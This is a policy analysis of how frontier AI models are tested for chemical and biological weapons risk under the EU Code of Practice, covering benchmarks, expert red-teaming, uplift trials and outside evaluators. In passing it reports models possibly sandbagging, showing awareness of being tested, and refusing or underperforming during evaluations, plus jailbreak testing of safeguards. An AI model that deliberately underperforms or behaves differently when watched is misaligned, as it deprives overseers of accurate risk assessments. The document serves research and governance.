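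The safety margin has to allow for the model improving after the tests, the tests missing part of its ability, and users finding a way past the safeguards. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin. That's understandable, since Anthropic tried to maintain a fixed sixfold buffer and failed, but it leaves the company to decide how cautious to be.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to wait for adequate safeguards. As a signatory of the Code, it is still committed to proceed only if the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. Anthropic sets the criteria for "acceptable" and could try to argue that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. But it has to justify those criteria to a regulator, which its own policy never required.

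### What Appendix 3 requires of the tests

Appendix 3 of the Code sets quality standards for the full assessment that comes before release, beginning with three scientific requirements. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test itself. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model would behave outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get the same result with the same data, code and conditions.

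The glossary gives examples of how to show each one. For internal validity, these include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeated runs under different conditions, and graders who don't know which answers came from the model. The 2023 MIT classroom exercise would probably not have met this standard.

High statistical power, meaning a high chance that a study detects a real effect, requires many participants. Hong and colleagues' trial had 153. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 400, split into two equal groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one in their cell-culture task at the usual significance cut-off.

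#### Elicitation

The Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Testers must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including through sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly. Samwald and colleagues list giving the model more computing time per answer as one method.

At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation ability of the misuse actors in the company's own scenarios and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. Testers therefore have to retrain the model if a scenario involves a well-funded team that could retrain a stolen copy, but they can do much less if every scenario involves a novice typing into a chatbot. A company can make its own tests easier by writing only modest scenarios, and the Code's only guard against this is a requirement that the number and detail of scenarios be "appropriate".

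#### Safeguards

Testers also examine how well the safeguards work, including when someone tries to jailbreak or retrain the model. The depth of this testing depends on how much the decision relies on the safeguards. A model that can barely answer a university biology question needs little testing of its classifiers. The classifiers need thorough testing if a company concedes that its model could seriously help a novice but releases it because it expects them to block that help. The company must also consider how likely the safeguards are to weaken later.

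#### People, time and access

Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests a relevant PhD, a published and widely used test, or three years of work in the field as evidence of this expertise. Teams should have enough computing power and staff to rerun tests and to find software bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

Testers should also get enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Four weeks is long enough for question sets and expert red-teaming but far too short for a laboratory trial with hundreds of people. A company that wants evidence from such a trial will have to start it on an earlier version of the model or rely on a trial of a similar model.

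Access should include, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

#### Outside evaluators

Qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff. The Code defines "independent external" evaluators as those who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free from its control when reaching conclusions. A biologist who only helps the company's staff write questions would not meet this requirement.

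A company needs an outside evaluator unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. If it found nobody qualified, it must treat the missing check as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could become common in this field. An evaluator needs expertise in chemical or biological weapons, experience in testing models and strong information security, and few organisations have all three. The Code doesn't require a company to delay release until a qualified evaluator is available.

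After release, companies must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. They can delay longer if publication would materially increase the risk, as a detailed account of a biological safety failure might well do.

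### No named test and no pass mark

The Code doesn't name any specific chemical or biological tests. It lists kinds of evaluation a company might use, such as question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies and stand-ins for classified material. A company could use only question sets and red-teaming. It could also, like OpenAI, concentrate on biology and rely on those results for chemistry. The Code doesn't clearly forbid this because it treats CBRN as one risk, but a regulator could reasonably question whether biology tests measure a model's skill with nerve agents.

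The Code also sets no pass mark. The company chooses the risk tiers, decides how test results relate to them and judges what risk is acceptable. It can estimate the risk as a probability distribution, or only with a phrase such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Two companies could therefore make opposite decisions on the same test score, as they could under the Seoul pledge.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 addresses these requirements by using the company's existing High and Critical levels as its upper two tiers. The tiers refer to capabilities, as the Code requires. For the biology model OpenAI released in October 2026, Critical served as the tier not yet reached.

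It is more doubtful that the tiers are measurable, because the lower two overlap and OpenAI relies on holistic judgment. The AI Office could accept that as the best the science allows, or ask for a score or success rate that separates one tier from the next. The Code doesn't define "measurable", so it supports either response.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a developer trains a model above the 10²⁵ threshold and plans to release it in Europe 13 weeks after notifying the Commission. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this notification among the duties for such models. The developer has no framework yet, and no public holidays affect the deadlines. The deadlines in the table come from the Code, while the dates for the search, tests and decision are one possible schedule that fits them.

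| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| During training | The developer runs quick, often automated tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as amounts of computing power |
| Week 0 | It notifies the Commission, and opens a public call for outside evaluators |
| By week 4 | It confirms its framework, then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days; the call for evaluators closes |
| Weeks 6 to 10 | Its own staff and the outside evaluators carry out the full tests |
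| Weeks 11 and 12 | It compares the results with its tiers, improves safeguards if necessary and decides |
| Week 13 | It releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report |
| By week 39 | It updates the Model Report, and does so at least every six months while the model is among its most capable |

The developer must confirm the framework no later than four weeks after notification and no later than two weeks before release. In this example, the four-week deadline comes first. If the developer wanted to release the model five weeks after notification, it would have to confirm the framework within three weeks of notification.

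The Model Report is the main evidence the AI Office receives. In it, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable, what would make that explanation fail, and how any outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with what the fully elicited model can do. It includes all the test results needed to understand the risk, along with the methods, scoring and any comparison with human performance.

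For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection keeps the company from showing only its most reassuring transcripts, and a biologist reading five of them can see whether the questions were hard and the grading sensible. But five samples will usually miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one case out of 100, the chance that five samples include one is only about 5%, compared with about 95% for 300 samples. The AI Office may ask for more than five.

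The Code of Practice lets a company release a model without official approval. The company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the Code requires an interim report that gives the company's reasons for going ahead but need not include detailed test results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees its detailed results on biological tests.

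The company can redact its report to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter more for CBRN tests than for any others, because governments classify some of the relevant knowledge. An American developer might be unable to show European officials the part of its testing that used classified information.

After release, the company must update the report if something materially undermines the report's reasoning, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable or an incident with a similar model. If the cause is a change the company makes to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

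Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on actual harm. The company has 10 days to report a death linked to its model and 15 days to report serious harm to health. A foiled plot has no such deadline, even if the model gave the plotter real help. The Code calls this a near miss and lists it as a reason to update the Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time". Chemical and biological weapons have rarely been used so far, so near misses may be the best warning anyone gets.

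### A shorter path for similar models

The Code relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", because many releases are smaller or cheaper versions of a model already on the market, and fully assessing each one would add little. The developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, which must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

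Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the new model:

- The developer doesn't foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks that are quick to run.
- Nothing else known about the new model, including its safeguards, suggests a material increase in risk.

If the reference model scored 62%, 48% and 71% on three biology benchmarks, a new model that scores 60%, 48% and 70% meets the second condition. One that scores 60%, 48% and 79% does not, even though only its third score is higher. A small increase is allowed if it doesn't materially raise the risk.

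The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. A coding model might be much better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at biology, in which case it would need outside evaluators for cyber offence but not for CBRN. For any risk where the model qualifies, the company is also exempt from offering outsiders free access after release. The company is exempt from the six-monthly update only if the model qualifies for every identified risk.

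This rule saves effort where the danger is lowest, but it is lenient toward older models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, seven weeks before the Code came out, and could not rule out that the model gave serious help with known weapons. Claude Opus 4 could still serve as a reference if Anthropic had no reason to consider its risks unacceptable with safeguards in place. A new model that scored no higher in biology and had equally good safeguards could then skip the external check.

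The Code's wording appears to prevent a company from relying on a chain of small increases, with each exempted model serving as the reference for a slightly better one. A reference model released since the Code must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes the exemptions as omitted parts of that assessment, so a model that used them would probably not qualify as the next reference.

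### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines under Article 101 of the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit is the higher of the two for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

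The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, the Office asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright.

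The questions about external evaluation apply directly to chem-bio testing, since CBRN is one of the risks for which the Code requires external evaluation. The later action that became public concerned AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission conceded OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing that report, which her outlet had not verified, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

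In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these published accounts mentions a fine, a recall or a dispute over a biological test.

The incidents exposed a disagreement about when the law begins to apply. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, written around the moment a model goes on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the powers apply before then. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, go further. They argue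 that current rules don't cover research, testing or development at all, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

A Commission spokesman rejected this. He said the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market, and gave biological or chemical misuse as an example. The dispute matters less for most chemical and biological scenarios than for hacking, because an outsider usually needs a released model, but it does matter if someone steals an unreleased one. The Code doesn't settle the question either. It requires a full assessment only before release, so a model that stays inside the company may get only the quick tests.

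### Higher than industry practice, and harder to check

The Code's definitions support the view that it requires more than companies were already doing. It defines "best practice" as what developers accept as the best available method. Evaluations, elicitation and risk estimates must at least meet the "state of the art", which goes beyond best practice. A company therefore can't comply just by showing that its biology tests are as good as its competitors'.

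The Code names chemical and biological risk and requires developers to set thresholds, use outside evaluators, and give a regulator the results. Neither of the earlier pledges, the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, included all of these. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that this minimum standard may shape expectations worldwide.

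Under the extra requirements, a developer that releases a significantly better model every two months would spend about half of that time in the four-week testing period, and would need outside specialists each time. Large developers can run some of this work in parallel. Small companies can't do so as easily, although the Code lets them write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations. The requirements would also hinder science if companies met them with blunt filters that block ordinary medical research. The Code therefore encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in biomedicine, though it acknowledges that these methods take more effort.

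I find the objection to the Code's discretion more serious.

The company writes the scenarios, sets the tiers, picks the tests and judges the result, so a developer that wants a lenient result can influence it at each step. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

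Flexible rules can work if the regulator can challenge a company's judgment. The Act gives the AI Office that power, since following the Code doesn't prove compliance, and the office can examine the random samples and unredacted reports. It also needs people who can tell a good virology test from a poor one. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 staff, after which the office had about 125 in autumn 2026. Their work covers far more than chemistry and biology.

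The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But it also needs access to the models. The New Indian Express reported that US export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

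## How the tests are done and what they have found

The EU Code and company policies leave the choice of tests to the developer. Developers use question sets, tasks that models do with software tools, red-teaming by specialists, and uplift trials. Models' scores on the automated tests have risen quickly and now often exceed those of human experts. Yet the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, and much of the debate about chem-bio risk is about how to reconcile these findings.

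### Question sets

A benchmark is a set of exam questions for models. Testers measure the share the model answers correctly and usually give the same questions to human experts as a baseline.

Developers often use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. In the format that Zhang and colleagues used, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess has one chance in 16 of being right with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten, so the experts' average of about 22% is well above chance.

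Models passed that average some time ago. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The scores in the table come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026). Anthropic updated its version of the test between the two cards to suit newer models.

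| Model | VCT score, older version | VCT score, updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.1% | 22.1% (same baseline) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 58% |

Opus 5 scores higher than Mythos 5 on the older version of the test and lower on the updated one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. The test still shows that the models outscore experts, but it is of little use for determining which of the newest models is the most capable.

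A low score on a question set is more informative than a high one. If a model can't answer practical questions about virology even when testers have brought out its full ability, it probably can't guide a novice through a long project. METR notes that until recently companies could use low scores to help rule out risk. A high score can't be used that way, but it also doesn't show that anyone could complete a project with the model's help.

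Testers call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The VCT isn't saturated by that definition, since the best scores in the table are below 60%. But a company can no longer use the test to rule out danger once every new model beats the experts, which happens well before saturation.

The comparison with experts is also limited, because the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, which is often the first thing a scientist does when an experiment fails. Scores from different developers may not be comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the 172 VCT questions that need images, so Beam's result covers only the other 107.

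Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the same pages could end up in a model's training data. Private questions avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check their quality.

### Tasks the model carries out with tools

Another kind of automated test measures whether a model can plan and analyse over many steps. The model gets a goal, software and a time limit, and testers score what it produces. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks of this kind and treats a score above 80% as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%.

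Other tasks use harmless material to measure skills that someone would need to design a new agent. Since 2018 the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given one such task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Each person gets a set of RNA sequences with measurements from an unnamed experiment, predicts the measurements for other sequences, and designs new sequences that should score highly. Dyno has never published the sequences, so models can't have memorised the answers.

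Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its predictions were better than those of 90% of the human participants, and one attempt beat the best human. Anthropic calls this ability "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. Failure would therefore be good evidence that a model is below CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons, but success doesn't show that a model has reached it.

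Automatic scoring can misjudge a model's answers. The research group SecureBio built a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic reports the results but plans to drop the test. It doubts that the results mean much in practice, because the scoring may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not.

Within two months, Anthropic also made its definition of a worrying result on this test much harder to meet. In July, it set its "high concern" level at a model that defeats every screening method for at least one of ten targets. In September, it required a model to defeat every method for all ten.

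Short tasks can also miss weaknesses that appear over a longer project. Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a harmless protein-design campaign meant to produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but it produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, after getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to rank the models firmly, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model, but no short test had shown the problem.

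### How tests underestimate a model

The simplest reason a model may score below its ability is that it refuses to answer. Most scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so OpenAI gave its October 2026 biology model a second score that accounted for refusals.

Testing a helpful-only model reduces the chance that refusals will hide what a model can do, but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. The company also suspects that this version showed poorer scientific judgment than the finished model. Both problems make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic says the finished model has similar weaknesses, so it stands by its conclusions, but with modestly less confidence.

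Weak elicitation has the same effect. In the basic version of the RNA task, models had two hours of tool use and could process about a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In another version, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from. It improved on every measure, so its basic score is well below its limit. A well-funded team would work for longer than two hours, so the longer version better shows what such a team could get from the model.

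A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do badly. Anthropic reported elevated awareness of testing in Opus 5, though in tests of the model's general conduct rather than its biology capabilities. Automated monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, but this is only mildly reassuring, since it would also find none if a model hid its ability well.

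### Red-teaming by specialists

In expert red-teaming, specialists work through dangerous scenarios with the model and rate how much it helps. Anthropic recruited experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to test Mythos 5.1. The experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer), and also rated how feasible the resulting plan was.

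The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the rating closest to CB-2.

The chemists' ratings covered most of the scale. The chemists may have tried different scenarios, prompted the model with different skill or applied different standards, and three ratings can't show which. The ratings are also opinions about uplift rather than measurements of it, because the method has no comparison group and each expert has to guess how well they would have done without the model.

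Red-teaming is better at revealing how a model fails. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 misjudged scale by a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and offered optimistic plans that it revised only when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. This supports the view that trained scientists may gain more than novices from the same model.

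Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise to approximate its threshold for novel weapons. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general microbiologist's team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure.

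This result fits least well with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2, because that threshold concerns a model that can replace scarce expertise. Seven of nine participants also said they could not have completed the task without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise can't show how much of the gap the model closed. CB-2 also concerns the work of world-leading specialists, and Anthropic describes the two in this exercise only as plant pathology specialists. With only five teams, the result is mainly a reason to run a larger exercise.

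### Uplift trials on paper and computer tasks

A controlled uplift trial adds the comparison group that red-teaming lacks. Ideally, graders mark the work without knowing who had the model.

*Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. It does not count OpenAI's earlier 100-person study. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

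Anthropic has since tested more highly trained people, but still in small numbers. For Mythos 5, it compared seven chemists with doctorates who had the model with three who had only the internet. A trial this small can detect only a very large effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that graders passed five of the seven plans made with the model and none of the other three. If the model made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 8% of the time.

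Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study in 2025 with 57 novices and eight sets of problems. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and working without them. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding task each.

Novices did much better on written questions when they had access to models. They scored 5.1% on the VCT without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. On a test of molecular biology, experts still scored higher than novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

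These results are weaker than they first appear. The novices' scores on the written tests came from only ten people, and some participants in the study had experience testing or prompting language models. The novices also had ample time, while the experts had a short time limit on each question.

On a long virology problem, novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this meant novices mainly had to read information rather than find it. If so, much of the models' help on the other tasks may have come from finding the right information. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others.

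Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. A trial's result therefore depends on people's skill with the model as well as the model's ability, and may underestimate the risk from someone who uses it better.

A good plan may also fail in practice. Even when participants with access to models said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A mistake that loses one mark on a test could ruin weeks of work in a laboratory.

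### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether models help novices do the physical work. In summer 2025 they gave 153 people eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together represent much of the laboratory work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many of them completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

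The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked, including search engines' AI summaries. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

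The researchers registered the design and main measure in advance, which kept them from choosing a more striking measure afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three developers, helped pay for the trial. The researchers consulted it on parts of the design, but it had no authority over them.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant, though more people succeeded with models than without them on four of the five tasks.

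The intermediate results were more favourable to the models. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. People with models also mastered cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions, so the remaining groups may no longer have been balanced by random assignment.

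### What four successes against five can show

The headline result rests on nine people. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The success rate of the group with models was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Assuming the internet group's rate is exact, that range corresponds to between one and 13 successes among the 77 people with models.

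The trial was also likely to miss a real effect because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had recruited enough people to detect a difference between about 14 successes without models and 31 with them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, or roughly 12 successes in 100 instead of seven. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

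After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed without AI, about 28 would succeed with it, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

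This estimate is the best single summary of the trial, but it doesn't establish that the models helped. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis only after the original one proved too weak.

It doesn't rule out substantial uplift either, partly because small gains can multiply across a project. In the earlier illustration of four equally difficult and independent stages, a 1.42-fold gain at each stage would make overall success about four times as likely, and a 2.62-fold gain would make it 47 times as likely. Real stages are not independent, since an able person tends to do well at several. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences in ability, and estimated a 1.32-fold gain for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 that includes a doubling.

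The trial gives strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models let most novices complete this work. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models, or about 21 people, would finish, but only four did. One of the trial's co-authors wrote in a METR post that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

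Narrow tests are a more accurate explanation than easy ones, at least for the VCT, on which specialists get most questions wrong. The expert who writes a test question has already noticed what matters, described it in technical terms and put it into a clear question. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of that before a model can help, and then judge whether the answer makes sense.

The trial supports this explanation. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped. Four in ten people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can capture details a novice can't describe. Better training might help, but more use alone apparently did not, since heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

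Another explanation is the sceptics' argument that hands-on skill is the real limit. Both groups preferred YouTube, which fits this argument, since people may learn some laboratory techniques better by watching them.

But the models' own mistakes also held people back, so hands-on skill can't explain the whole result. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without models succeeded. Assembling DNA depended more on analysis and on choosing the right materials, and the models often gave wrong answers on that task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

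That makes the third explanation, that models have since improved, especially important. The models in the trial were weak at analysing genetic sequences, but by September 2026 Anthropic's model was matching top specialists at a task involving RNA sequences. A novice with a 2026 model might therefore avoid some of the mistakes that stopped people in 2025. But this prediction relies on a computer test, and the trial is the best evidence that success on such tests may not carry over to the laboratory. Only a new trial can settle the question, and there appears to be no public laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models yet.

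The two kinds of evidence also conflict less than they appear to. Benchmarks measure a model's knowledge precisely, whereas the trial's estimate of the model's effect on people is very uncertain. If a model knew far more than most virologists and raised a novice's success at a typical task by 40%, both sets of results would look much as they do now.

The trial's result should therefore count as strong evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but as much weaker evidence about novices using today's. It provides almost no evidence about trained scientists. It also provides little evidence about acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, because the researchers supplied both.

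Such trials are slow. According to METR's post, this one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, cost more, an estimated $2.9 million, so cost is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using the results to check what the quicker tests can predict.

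This division of labour is sensible for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can tighten safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger. METR concedes that it doesn't work for releases that a company can't reverse, such as a model with published weights. METR also notes that trials with expert teams working on novel designs would be much harder to run, though the companies' upper thresholds depend on that kind of evidence.

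### The evidence behind company findings

For known weapons, the companies have based their public findings mainly on question sets, tool-based tasks and small trials on paper. These tests can no longer rule out danger, so the findings have been precautionary. For example, Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons.

Assessments of novel weapons rely less on automated tests and more on expert judgment. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 mainly because red-teamers found that it rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts would catch. These are useful observations about real weaknesses, but they come from a few people working with a version of the model that may have performed worse than the finished one.

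Models are also getting closer to the CB-2 threshold. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold in June 2026, it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a novel biological weapon.

How much testing a model gets depends on how it compares with earlier ones. Anthropic included an uplift trial in its tests of both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For Opus 5, it used only automated tests because it judged the model less capable than Mythos 5, which it had already placed below CB-2. The two models' automated scores were about equal, so the judgment that Opus 5 was weaker depended on evidence such as the three runs of the protein-design campaign. Relying on this comparison saves effort, but any error in judging Mythos 5 would carry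 over to Opus 5.

The evidence is thinnest for chemical weapons. In Anthropic's 2026 system cards, every automated test that informs the company's chemical and biological findings concerns biology, and the company did no dedicated chemical red-teaming for Opus 5. For Mythos 5.1, the published evidence on chemistry consists largely of ratings from three experts, who disagreed.

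## Testing by outside experts and government institutes

Companies' published findings on chemical and biological risk are based largely on tests they ran themselves and specialists they chose. Outside testers could catch what those tests miss, and companies have promised to use them since the White House commitments of 2023. But developers mostly set the terms of the outside testing, and much of what the testers learn stays private.

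### Why companies promised outside tests

A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest. It earns nothing from a model it withholds, and the people who judge a borderline biology result usually know the planned launch date. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes the point in milder terms, describing outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation".

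Outsiders may also know things that a software company doesn't. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes an early project on biological risks and warns that such work takes a great deal of specialists' time. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company can't get it simply by hiring experts. A government tester with the right clearance can judge whether a model's answer would remove a real obstacle for a weapons maker and warn the developer without explaining exactly why.

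### How an engagement works

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers and described the three forms their work takes. In one, independent evaluation, an outside group tests the model with its own methods. In another, expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their field and fill in a survey. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, experts tried a helpful-only model on biological scenarios of their own and scored how much it would help someone like them compared with a novice.

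The third form is a methodology review, which suits tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained them towards dangerous abilities to see whether a malicious user could bring them to the High level in areas such as biology. Outside experts reviewed the methods and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final training process in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

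The terms matter as much as the method:

- **Model version.** Testers may get early versions, and those working on biosecurity have tested models both with and without safeguards.
- **Time.** The longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's later 2025 comparison of companies. That is shorter than the four weeks the EU Code describes as appropriate for most tests.
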